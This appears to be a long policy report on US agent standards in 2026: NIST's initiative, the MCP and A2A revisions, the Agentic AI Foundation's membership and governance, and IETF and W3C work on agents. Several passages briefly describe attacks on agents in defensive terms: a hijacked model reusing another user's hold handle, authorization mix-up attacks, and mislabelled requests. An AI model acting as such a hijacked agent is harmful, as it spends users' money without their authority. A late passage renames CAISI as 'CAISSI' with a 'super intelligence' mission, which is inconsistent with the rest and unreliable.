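Two days after the launch, CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026) quoted blunt criticism of NIST from Gary Phipps, head of customer success at Helmet Security, a start-up that sells security for agents. NIST had taken about two years to finish its AI Risk Management Framework, and in that time, Phipps said, generative AI had appeared, spread and begun to reshape corporate security. He said NIST was now responding to agents with "more RFIs, more listening sessions, more convening".

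Phipps also doubted that the Initiative could secure American dominance, because he believed standards follow dominance rather than create it. MCP's history supports this view, since the protocol had spread well before the Initiative began. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank that also replied to the RFI, put the Initiative in the context of competition with China. Its *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) described Washington as trying to place agents "at the center of American technology dominance".

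His objection is strongest against new formal standards. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reported that Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's international engagement on AI standards, acknowledged in May that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older, predictive AI systems. Guidance on existing standards can be much quicker. Because OAuth already exists, NIST can advise companies to stop sharing passwords with agents without first developing a new standard.

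In March 2026, Anthropic judged that there was still some time to prepare, because most attackers earned more from fake emails and ransomware than from attacks on agents. It expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data. But companies were already making their security decisions. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation group that they had days, not months, to connect agents to company systems, and many reused old keys because this was easiest. Even good guidance would therefore arrive after the first installations, which companies would have to pay to replace.

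### Does industry-led work favour large companies?

Large companies can afford to send engineers to every meeting and lawyers to every consultation. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. A rule that requires constant monitoring of every agent, for instance, might add little to Amazon's costs but be too expensive for a five-person firm that makes a hotel-booking tool. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other commenter that directly raised the effect on competition.

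Wallsten and Oh Lam took the concern seriously but did not yet see a major problem. The comments came from model developers, cloud companies, identity vendors and others, and no part of the market was concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the result. This addresses the fear that a single company will capture the process, but not ACT's point about cost. Large firms that disagree on other issues can still support rules that only large firms can afford. Some, such as Microsoft and Google, sell models, cloud services and identity products, so they have influence in several parts of the market.

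Anthropic presented open protocols as a way to protect competition. An open protocol spares a small hotel-booking firm from building a separate version of its service for each AI company, but the protocol's next version could still add expensive requirements that the firm had no say in.

Anthropic was also concerned about the power of the intermediaries that filter traffic to many websites. It argued that if agents that identify themselves honestly are more likely to be blocked or charged a fee, developers will have a reason to disguise their agents. It wanted each website's owner to decide how to treat agents. A small hotel, however, may prefer to leave that decision to its security provider because it cannot investigate every new agent itself. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its agents reaching websites freely. An identity standard could serve both sides if the hotel could choose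 the rules and the provider only applied them.

### The listening sessions

CAISI also planned to hear from organisations that buy and use AI. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* announced virtual workshops in April 2026 for health care, financial services and education. CAISI wanted examples of AI projects that had succeeded or failed, and the circumstances that made the difference. It especially sought people who choose, evaluate and install AI systems. Apart from the banks, few of them had commented on the RFI.

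Applicants had one page to describe the barriers in their own organisation and relate them to one or more common uses. A hospital might explain that it could not let an agent schedule appointments because its records system could not limit the agent to one patient's records. Places were limited. CAISI extended the deadline to 31 March and was still reviewing applications on 9 April, according to NIST.

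As of early December 2026, CAISI does not appear to have published any findings from the sessions. GovCIO Media reported that Stevie Bergman, CAISI's head of applied systems, discussed the work on the three sectors at a conference in Washington on 6 May and said that what CAISI learned from experts could lead to papers and guidelines. She gave no results or publication date. Anyone can check CAISI's summary of the RFI comments against the comments themselves, but there is no comparable public record of what hospitals, banks and schools told CAISI.

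## The protocols are revised and come under one foundation (July to October 2026)

While CAISI worked through the replies from the spring, the maintainers of MCP and A2A were changing the protocols. A2A had reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and a new MCP specification followed on 28 July. Both releases broke existing software. In August, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and by October NIST was also a member.

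### MCP without sessions

A busy travel company runs many identical copies of its flight server, and a program called a load balancer spreads requests among them. The November 2025 version of MCP worked poorly with this setup. After the opening handshake, the server could issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. If a later request reached a different copy, that copy had no record of the session and the request failed. Operators could send each client to the same copy every time, or make all the copies share a store of sessions, but both add cost and new ways to fail.

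Not every server had this problem. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that developers had to use the handshake but could omit the session identifier. The database company Supabase ran its server without sessions but found it hard to support elicitation, the feature for asking a user to confirm something.

The July version removes both the handshake and the session. MCP is now stateless, meaning that each request contains everything the protocol needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. The flight search from the earlier example now looks like this:

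```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: searchFlights
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "searchFlights",
    "arguments": {
      "origin": "Boston",
      "destination": "Chicago",
      "date": "2026-03-09"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
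      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "travel-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The headers repeat the operation and tool name given in the body of the request. A company's network gateway can use the headers to let an agent search for flights but not book them, without reading the body. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, since an attacker could otherwise label a booking as a search.

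A server can still store information between requests. The release candidate's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends doing this with an explicit handle. For example, the flight server could hold a fare and return the identifier `hold-52`, which the model then enters as an ordinary input when it books. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. But a hijacked model could also enter someone else's handle, so the server has to check that `hold-52` belongs to the employee whose access token came with the request.

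The revision also changes how servers ask users questions. In the old version, the server kept a connection open while it waited for an answer. Now it returns an unfinished result marked `input_required`, with a question such as "aisle or window?". The client sends the original request again with the answer and a block of data that records how far the server had got. Any copy of the server can then continue the job. A server may ask questions only while it is handling a client's request, which should prevent unexpected prompts.

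Statelessness makes it harder to recover from a broken connection. The old version let a client resume an interrupted stream and collect the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must now send the request again under a new identifier. Repeating a search is harmless, but if the request was to buy a ticket, the server may already have bought it, and the repeated request could buy a second one unless the developer has added a way to recognise duplicates.

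### Discovery and extensions

A client used to get information about what a server could do from the handshake. It can now get this by sending a `server/discover` request, which every server must support. The reply lists the server's protocol versions and features. A client that doesn't need the list can send the flight search right away, and it gets an error if the versions don't match.

The new version also lets clients keep such replies for a while. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* gives an example in which a client may reuse the server's description for an hour and different users may share it. A large flight server therefore has to send its description much less often.

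Extensions are optional additions to the protocol, with their own version numbers and maintainers. MCP had them before, but without a formal process for approving them. Official extensions now include:

- MCP Apps, which lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a seat map, that the host displays in an isolated frame.
- Tasks, for jobs whose results arrive later. This was an experimental part of the core protocol in November 2025.
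- Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an employer decide through its sign-in service which servers its employees' agents can reach, so that employees do not have to approve each connection.

This arrangement keeps the core small. A server that finds flights within a second does not need Tasks. But two products could already conform to MCP and share few features, and extensions add to that problem. If an agency's flight search takes ten minutes and the travel assistant does not support Tasks, the agency's server has to keep the assistant waiting or refuse the job.

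The revision broke a good deal of software. A client that implements only the old version cannot use a server that implements only the new one. Developers who built on the experimental tasks feature have to rewrite that code. The revision also removes the request that listed all of a client's tasks, because a server without sessions cannot safely determine which tasks to show. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) reported the effect on the advertising industry.

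The maintainers also marked sampling and two other features for removal, though all three will keep working for at least twelve months. Once sampling is removed, the developer of a small flight server that uses the host's AI model this way will have to pay a model provider directly.

Official software libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# reduced the work of moving to the new version by supporting it on the day of its release. The release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of the main libraries at close to half a billion a month. This shows heavy use but not the number of users, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

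The maintainers do not intend to make such a break again. A new policy requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. A proposed change to the standard also cannot become final until the project's suite of automated conformance tests includes one for it. These rules make MCP easier to cite in a contract or a government guide. If the NCCoE had published step-by-step instructions for the November 2025 version, parts of them would have been out of date eight months later.

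### Tighter authorization in MCP

A travel assistant may use a dozen servers, each with its own authorization server. This makes possible a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code that a legitimate one issued. The July version requires clients to check the issuer's name, if the response includes it, before they exchange the code for a token. But it only recommends ("SHOULD") that authorization servers include the name, so the defence fails when one omits it. The maintainers expect a later version to make clients reject responses without the name.

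Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. The July version discourages dynamic client registration, in which an unfamiliar client registers itself with an authorization server on the spot, and favours the published client descriptions that MCP added in November 2025. None of these changes would have stopped the hijacked booking agent in the earlier example, because its token was valid.

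### A2A version 1.0

The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A 1.0 as the protocol's first stable specification. Its designers kept the agent card, the task and the three ways of carrying messages, but changed how programs write them. In the new format, the employee's agent sends the travel agency this request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-1",
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
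    "message": {
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Find a flight from Boston to Chicago on 9 March." }
      ],
      "messageId": "msg-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The earlier version labelled this part of the message with `"kind": "text"`, while version 1.0 relies on the field name `text` alone. Version 1.0 also renames the task state *working* to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A program that looks for `kind` won't find it and may fail, though a person would hardly notice the change. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, notes that the release broke every program that read version 0.3 messages.

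The new names come from a single file that defines all of A2A's data. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this file authoritative, and developers must generate other versions from it instead of editing them by hand. This should keep the JSON-RPC, gRPC and plain HTTP forms from becoming inconsistent.

A company can switch versions gradually because its agent card can now list several addresses in order, each with its own protocol version. The travel agency could therefore serve old and new clients at the same time. The software libraries can also handle both versions, although they were not all ready at the same time. The JavaScript library reached a stable 1.0 only on 22 July, four months after the specification.

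Version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks. Previously, if an employee's agent lost the identifier of a flight search, it could not find the search again. MCP's maintainers removed the equivalent request four months later, which shows how differently the two projects handle long jobs.

### Security and conformance in A2A

Version 1.0 specifies how a client verifies the signature on an agent card. The signer and the client first convert the card to one fixed form, because a difference in spacing or field order would make verification fail even if the content were the same.

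Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains that the designers also updated the OAuth options, removing the method in which an application directly collects the user's password and adding one for devices without a convenient browser. A card can also require protection against intercepted authorization codes, as MCP already does, or a connection in which both sides present certificates.

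The most important change for delegation concerns how agents handle permission requests during a task. When the agency's agent pauses a task to ask for access to the employee's airline account, the employee's agent can answer, negotiate or refuse. If the employee's agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

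Version 1.0 adds two safeguards. Credentials should be sent outside the chain of A2A messages, because otherwise every agent that passes them on could read them. The paused state does not itself authorize anything, and an agent may not assume that a credential for one interruption covers later messages in the same task. These rules narrow the gap in version 0.3, but only if agents follow them. A2A still has no standard field for the employer's $400 limit, so an agency's agent that never pauses to ask can still omit it.

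Developers have three ways to test an A2A agent. The A2A Inspector displays an agent's messages and reports errors in them. The Integration Testing Kit checks whether the project's libraries work with one another, and sample programs show whether a new server can still communicate with an old client. MCP's conformance suite serves a similar purpose, and its results also determine each library's official rating. Model Context Protocol reports that the Ruby library passed all of the suite's tests for both versions the suite scores.

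Neither project certifies products. A passing result means only that messages have the right form. The airline could still refuse the employer's credentials, or the agency's agent could still misread "9 March".

### The AAIF's members and fees

The Linux Foundation set up the AAIF on 9 December 2025. According to the founding announcement, Agentic AI Foundation (2025), it began with three donated projects: MCP, from Anthropic; goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, from OpenAI.

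Companies pay to join, and the amount determines their formal influence. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat listed |
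| Associate | Free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Platinum places are left, so no other company can buy one.

Membership grew from 49 organisations at the founding to 146 in February 2026, 190 in May and 305 by 22 October. The members include Chinese companies. Huawei and Lenovo joined as Gold members in February, as Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced, and Alibaba had joined by August. Ant Group, a financial technology company, was among seven new Gold members in October.

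Anthropic had told NIST that bodies like this one keep agent standards under American stewardship. All eight Platinum members are American, which supports that claim, but Chinese members can join the working groups.

A2A came to the AAIF from another part of the Linux Foundation, so the legal change was small. The AAIF announced the move on 17 August, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed on 27 August that the AAIF had accepted the project. The AAIF has not merged the two protocols, but their maintainers now share a foundation, which may help them deal with overlaps such as the two different kinds of task.

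### Who decides a change to a protocol

The governing board sets the AAIF's strategy. It appointed a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to add them. David Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, describes this structure in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026).

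A separate group controls the text of each protocol. MCP has lead maintainers and a larger group of core maintainers. The lead maintainers include David Soria Parra, who helped invent MCP at Anthropic, and the core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Contributors submit proposals as public documents, each with a sponsor. A2A has a technical steering committee whose members come from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Google, according to Microsoft (2026).

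A company that pays $350,000 therefore gets a say in the foundation's direction, but no vote on technical decisions such as how MCP handles a dropped connection. This separation is weaker in practice because several Platinum members also employ the people who maintain the protocols.

The AAIF also has seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and trust, security and privacy, and agentic commerce. Members of every tier can take part. The identity and trust group's task is similar to NIST's work, since it covers how agents manage identities and establish trust for transactions while a human stays involved. The groups can only make proposals to the board and technical committee.

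### How close the AAIF comes to a consensus body

Federal policy prefers standards from bodies with an open, balanced and fair process, as OMB defines it in Circular A-119. The AAIF does best on openness. Anyone can read the specifications and propose changes to MCP without joining or paying, and anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, held every two weeks. Universities and non-profits join for free. A hotel-software firm with fewer than 100 employees pays $10,000 to join if it does not yet belong to the Linux Foundation.

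Balance is the weakest point. Six of the eight Platinum members sell AI models or cloud services, and the other two, Block and Bloomberg, are large technology users. Airlines, hotels, consumers and universities have no reserved seat. At list price, the eight Platinum members pay a total of $2.8 million and have eight seats, while the Gold members, of whom the AAIF's announcements name at least 47, pay $9.4 million and share one. Rivalry among the eight offers some protection, since Google and Microsoft will not readily accept a rule that favours Amazon, but all of them could accept one that is expensive for small firms.

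The record on due process is mixed. MCP's maintainers published the July revision as a release candidate on 21 May, which gave developers ten weeks to test it and report problems. Written proposals and the new removal policy also give fair notice. Publishing drafts openly makes it easy to object but does not oblige maintainers to answer, whereas a formal standards body would have to consider objections under published rules and resolve conflicts impartially.

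Neither Nalley's account nor the membership terms mention an appeal to an impartial panel. The open licence still allows a rival version, but a small firm gains little from a protocol that nobody else uses.

On this evidence, the AAIF looks like a well-run industry consortium but probably doesn't meet OMB's definition of a consensus body. Federal agencies can still use its protocols under the exceptions in OMB's circular. The AAIF could come closer to meeting the definition fairly easily by adding an appeals procedure and reserving board seats for users and public-interest groups.

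### NIST's contacts with the protocol makers

The first documented meeting took place on 20 February 2026, three days after the Initiative's launch, when CAISI's acting director spoke at the India AI Impact Summit alongside representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the discussion. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto presented MCP, the Google DeepMind representative presented A2A, and the acting director presented the Initiative. The moderator, a White House adviser, said MCP was becoming the industry standard.

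CAISI's director did not endorse either protocol. He compared the Initiative to brake lights, which he said were red because industry had agreed on the colour with NIST's help, without a government mandate. The example is poor because federal vehicle safety rules require red brake lights. Still, on the panel the centre was dealing publicly with the makers of MCP and A2A, while its launch pages named neither.

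The other evidence from the spring is indirect. Several Platinum members replied to the RFI, and in its concept paper the NCCoE asked about support for MCP. At the MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) in April, speakers from Runlayer, a security company and AAIF member, discussed how NIST and others were responding to the problem of delegation.

On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed NIST among 18 new Associate members. Other public bodies had already joined. Sandia National Laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the US Army were among the new members in May, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026).

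As an Associate, NIST can take part in technical work and propose new working groups, but it has no vote or board seat. In its reply to the RFI, Anthropic had urged CAISI to seek a similar observer or advisory role.

The AAIF's list does not show whether CAISI, the Information Technology Laboratory or another part of NIST will do the work. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NIST has proposed a change to MCP or A2A or led one of the AAIF's working groups.

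## Agent standards in the international bodies and the American position (2026)

The AAIF probably doesn't meet OMB's definition of a consensus body, so the formal standards bodies still matter to federal buyers. They also matter to regulators abroad because of trade law. Four of them are relevant to agents. The IETF writes technical standards for the internet, and the W3C writes them for the web. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

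| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Work that bears on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individuals, with no membership | Rough consensus in a working group, then review by a steering group | Chartered groups on discovery, identity and authorization, and a proposal on communication |
| W3C | Member organisations in working groups, anyone in community groups | Consensus, then review by the members | Community groups on agent communication |
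| SC 42 | National standards bodies, with ANSI for the United States | Consensus, then one vote per country | General AI standards that also apply to agents |
| ITU-T | Governments, with companies as a second class of member | Mostly consensus, with governments holding the decisive votes | Study groups on networks, security and multimedia |

The IETF has gone furthest with agent protocols.

### From a draft to a standard at the IETF

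People take part in the IETF as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. Working groups decide by rough consensus, which requires more than a majority: the chairs judge whether the group has dealt with the serious objections.

An idea can have very different standing there, depending on how far it has got:

- An individual's Internet-Draft has no official standing. Anyone can post one, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.
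- A "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, is a meeting about a topic that may be ripe for new work. Some BoFs aim to form a working group and others only explore a problem, as the IETF (2026) explained before its July meeting in Vienna.
- A chartered working group has a written mandate from the steering group, and it can adopt an individual's draft as its own.
- An RFC is a finished, published document. Only some RFCs are standards. Others merely inform.

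The labels can mislead. Zhang (2026), a February draft with an author at the Beijing company AsiaInfo, proposes that agents collaborate through special gateways. Its header names the "DMSC Working Group", but no such group existed. DMSC was a mailing list, and its July BoF was not meant to form a working group. The IETF marked the request in *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) as approved in June, but approval only gave the proposers a slot at the July meeting.

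The "AIMS" draft on agent identity illustrates the process up to adoption. In March 2026, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) described how existing standards could identify agents and control their access. Its first four authors worked for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity. At that point the draft was their own opinion, and a vendor that advertised "compliance with the IETF's agent identity standard" would have been wrong, because the text was neither the IETF's nor a standard.

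Kasselman and colleagues posted their last individual version on 6 July. By late August, the working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which deals with identities for programs, was deciding whether to adopt it. The group had adopted it by 9 September, and a working-group document now replaces the individual one.

Adoption gives the working group control of the text, so the authors can no longer settle disputes alone. The draft must still pass review by the working group and the steering group before it becomes an RFC. Even then it may not become a standard, because the March version was intended only as an informational RFC and the July version listed no intended status.

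### Finding another company's agent

A2A does not include a catalogue of agents, leaving others to supply one. The IETF now has a working group on part of this problem, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), and the group's short history shows how the IETF narrows a proposal.

At the BoF on 21 July, participants disagreed about how far discovery should reach. Eric Rescorla asked whether anyone expected to search the whole internet for an agent that can translate French into English. He considered that implausible, and Jonathan Rosenberg called it unsolvable, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Others objected to leaving trust out of the group's scope. Usama Sardar pointed out that if a client finds agents across the internet, some of them may be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the steering group member responsible, closed the session unsure whether it would lead to a working group.

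The BoF's chairs then reworked the draft charter with participants on the mailing list, limiting the group to simple discovery. On 31 August Roman Danyliw, another member of the steering group, blocked the new draft, so it could not proceed until his objection was resolved. According to IETF ballot records, he asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the whole internet, and whether telling the group to "consider" protecting the information meant it could ignore the matter. He also objected that the draft never defined the "minimum discovery information" that clients would receive.

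IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the approved charter dated 22 October, deals with most of this. Discovery beyond one organisation now takes place between cooperating parties that already trust each other. The group "will provide integrity", so a client can detect whether someone has altered the information. The minimum information includes an agent's type, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers.

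Suppose the employer has a contract with a hotel chain. With a DAWN protocol, the booking agent could look up all the agents at the chain's domain and find that one of them takes reservations over A2A. It could not use the protocol to find the cheapest room in Chicago, because the charter excludes open-ended search and ranking. The charter also excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether an agent deserves trust.

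This result is modest but probably useful. Companies can build simple discovery on existing technology, such as the domain name system, and the group's chairs, Adrian Farrel and Wes Hardaker of Google, will not have to settle what "trustworthy" means first. But DAWN helps least where the parties don't know each other.

### A session under MCP and A2A

The proposal for agentproto, a group on agent communication, comes closer to competing with MCP and A2A. In January 2026 its supporters wanted to use A2A as the baseline for a new IETF agent protocol, according to Dave Raggett's message to a W3C community group. The IETF slides for the BoF show that by July they had narrowed the plan to a session layer and a framework. The session layer would sit beneath MCP and A2A and track work as it passes between agents.

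In the proposers' example, a business traveller tells the agents "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" while several companies' systems are already working on the trip. The cancellation has to reach the hotel's agent, possibly through an intermediary, without waiting for any large file transfer to finish. The proposers argued that neither HTTP nor the other common ways of carrying web traffic can do this well.

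IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) show that many in the room were unconvinced by the design. MCP's maintainers were five days away from removing sessions from their protocol, so Maxwell Gerber asked how a new session layer would fit with it. A2A already has an identifier that links related tasks. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of two protocols that already worked at scale would rebuild them on top of an IETF layer. Ted Hardie suggested dropping the idea of a session and defining how context moves between parties. MCP's and A2A's developers might then see the work as an addition to their protocols rather than a replacement.

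The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

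The second and third results seem to contradict each other, since the scope was part of the charter. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, thought people had taken "correct" to mean "complete". Perhaps many also wanted to form a group first and work out its task later. The last two rows are more worrying for the proposal. MCP spread because companies built it into products, but more than three times as many people here offered to write or review documents as to write software.

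None of these counts was binding, and the discussion moved to a mailing list. A maintainer of MCP had already proposed a change to the charter, which suggests that the project would rather influence this work than ignore it. DAWN's October charter mentions agentproto among the working groups it will coordinate with, which hints that the IETF expected to charter agentproto. However, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* still listed it as a BoF without a charter in July.

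### Who asked for this, and who may know

At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, another BoF discussed delegation and traceability, the problem behind the $640 ticket. It was called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. The WIMSE and OAuth working groups also met jointly and discussed whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) thought the main reason to identify an agent was to determine who is liable when, for example, it exceeds a travel budget.

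Flanagan also warned that solving the problem too thoroughly could endanger privacy. A record of visits to airline websites reveals that someone may be travelling, but a full record of delegated instructions might reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, has little money and is going to a job interview that the current employer does not know about. Several services could piece this together if each sees the same identifiers. The airline needs to know that somebody with authority set a $400 limit, but it often doesn't need that person's name.

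### W3C community groups

Anyone can propose a community group at the W3C, and taking part is free. Community groups can publish reports, but only a working group, whose charter the W3C's members have reviewed, can produce a W3C standard.

The community groups took an interest in agents early. In March 2025, *WG - Agent-to-Agent LLM Communication Standardization* (Marro, 2025) announced a small group to agree on message formats and on how agents describe their abilities. Marro, a doctoral student at Oxford, said its members included the creators of all the major agent protocols, but that list became out of date when Google launched A2A a month later. The name "working group" was informal and gave the project no official standing.

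A more recent example is the W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, whose draft charter focuses on the meaning of messages rather than their transport. It covers how agents describe capabilities, intentions and delegated authority in a form that machines can interpret. A related problem, which MCP and A2A leave open, is that one travel agency may write `fare` where another writes `priceUSD`. With a shared vocabulary, the AI model would not have to guess what each field means. But large companies would have to adopt it, and a community group has few ways to persuade them.

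### SC 42 and ITU-T

SC 42 works on AI in general. Its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is much broader than the usual meaning in 2026 and includes, for example, robot vacuum cleaners. Another of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The employer could obtain certification under it to show that someone is responsible for the booking agent and reviews its risks. Neither standard contains a message format or a way to check an agent's authority.

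National delegations to SC 42 write the standards and vote on them. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. This makes SC 42 slow compared with MCP, which had two major revisions in eight months. The process suits definitions and management rules, which change less often than protocols.

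Governments are full members of ITU-T, and companies can join as "sector members", which do much of the drafting. Its standards are called Recommendations and are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. ITU-T is strongest in telecommunications, where operators and ministries already use its work. At the agentproto BoF, Arnaud Taddei urged the IETF to draw on the ITU's work and to avoid redefining identity and meaning, which others were already working on.

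### Overlap and gaps

With so many groups working on agent standards, duplication is a worry. On 18 March 2026 the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session just to list the efforts, including those at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, 2026). One IETF mailing list mentioned there already covered discovery, access to documents and communication between agents.

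Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026) nevertheless found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. Two IETF groups illustrate why. AI Preferences lets a publisher state whether AI systems may use its content, for example for training, but does not check who is visiting the site. Web Bot Auth, which the steering group chartered in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025), develops a cryptographic way for automated visitors to prove who they are. A hotel could use the first to keep its reviews out of training data and the second to recognise the employer's booking agent.

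Flanagan's finding holds up for the chartered groups, whose charters keep them apart. It is weaker for the proposals:

| Problem | Who is working on it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent | DAWN, A2A's agent card, separate directories such as AGNTCY's | High, unless DAWN's protocol simply leads the client to the card |
| Proving an agent's identity | WIMSE, OAuth, Web Bot Auth, W3C community groups | Moderate, since the first two coordinate and the third deals with websites |
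| Keeping track of a shared job | agentproto, A2A, MCP's Tasks extension | High |
| Common terms | SC 42, DAWN, the AAIF, W3C community groups | High, but cheap to fix |
| Judging whether an unknown agent is honest | DAWN excludes it, and A2A leaves it to the client | A gap |

At the DAWN meeting, John Zinky proposed limiting the work to using a name to find an agent card and a few related records, which would turn the overlap in the first row into a division of labour. The problem in the last row is more serious because each group has a good reason to leave trust to somebody else, but the traveller's agent still has to decide whether to pay.

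### From "global engagement" to "dominance"

NIST has two aims for these bodies that do not fit together easily. Under the Initiative's first pillar, it wants to "maintain leadership on AI agents at international standards bodies". CAISSI, the centre in charge, has a mission that goes further, which is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. Under the same item on its NIST mission page, its duties include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

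Pairing the two makes sense because trade rules tie national regulations to international standards. For example, a European regulator might want every booking agent to record its purchases. If an ISO standard for such records already existed and American products followed it, the regulator would have a strong reason to use it, and American companies would not have to build a separate European version.

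NIST's 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards called for standards that rest on sound science, reflect the needs of people in many countries and come from an open, consensus-based process. It also treated stronger international relationships as a goal in their own right. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST to write the plan, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

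The plan therefore no longer has a mandate, and CAISSI's mission is the better guide to current policy where the two differ. Much of the plan's practical approach survives because it never depended on the order. The 1995 Act still directs agencies to use consensus standards, ANSI's 2026 strategy still supports private leadership, and NIST still offers early drafts to standards organisations through its Zero Drafts project.

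The change is also smaller than the new wording makes it seem. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy on standards for emerging technologies already referred to American leadership and to strategic competitors that sought to influence international standards. The word "dominance" is new. A country can lead a committee with the other members' agreement by doing more of the work, but it is hard to see why they would agree to be dominated.

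### The argument about China

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) welcomed the Initiative partly because, it said, Chinese entities "often dominate" international technical bodies. As evidence of Chinese strength in agents, FDD cited new agent models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, Meta's purchase of the agent company Manus, and the Chinese military's interest in swarms of autonomous weapons. These examples show that China competes in agents, but not that it controls the standards.

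The IETF's records are better evidence that Chinese companies were helping to set the agenda. According to the affiliations in the draft minutes, five of the eight people who presented the agentproto proposal worked for Huawei, China Mobile or Alibaba, and at least one of them took part in each of the four presentations. Speakers from Huawei Canada and China Mobile introduced the problem and the use cases at the DAWN BoF, according to IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026). AsiaInfo's gateway draft came from Beijing.

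They set the agenda but did not control the outcome. Attendees rejected agentproto's initial scope by more than three to one, and DAWN's charter ended up much narrower than the early discussion. Companies such as Amazon Web Services and Ping Identity led the work on identity through the AIMS draft. The proposals also did not divide along national lines. Engineers from Cisco and Alibaba presented together, and Nokia joined Huawei and China Mobile in explaining why the work was needed.

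The concern has more force at ITU-T, where governments have more power. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese participants proposed a redesign of the internet's core protocols there, called "New IP". Critics feared that it would give states more control over networks, and Western governments and engineers opposed it. The proposal failed only because enough informed people turned up to argue against it. If a similar proposal were made for agents, such as requiring every agent to register with a national authority, the United States would need people there who understood both the technology and the consequences.

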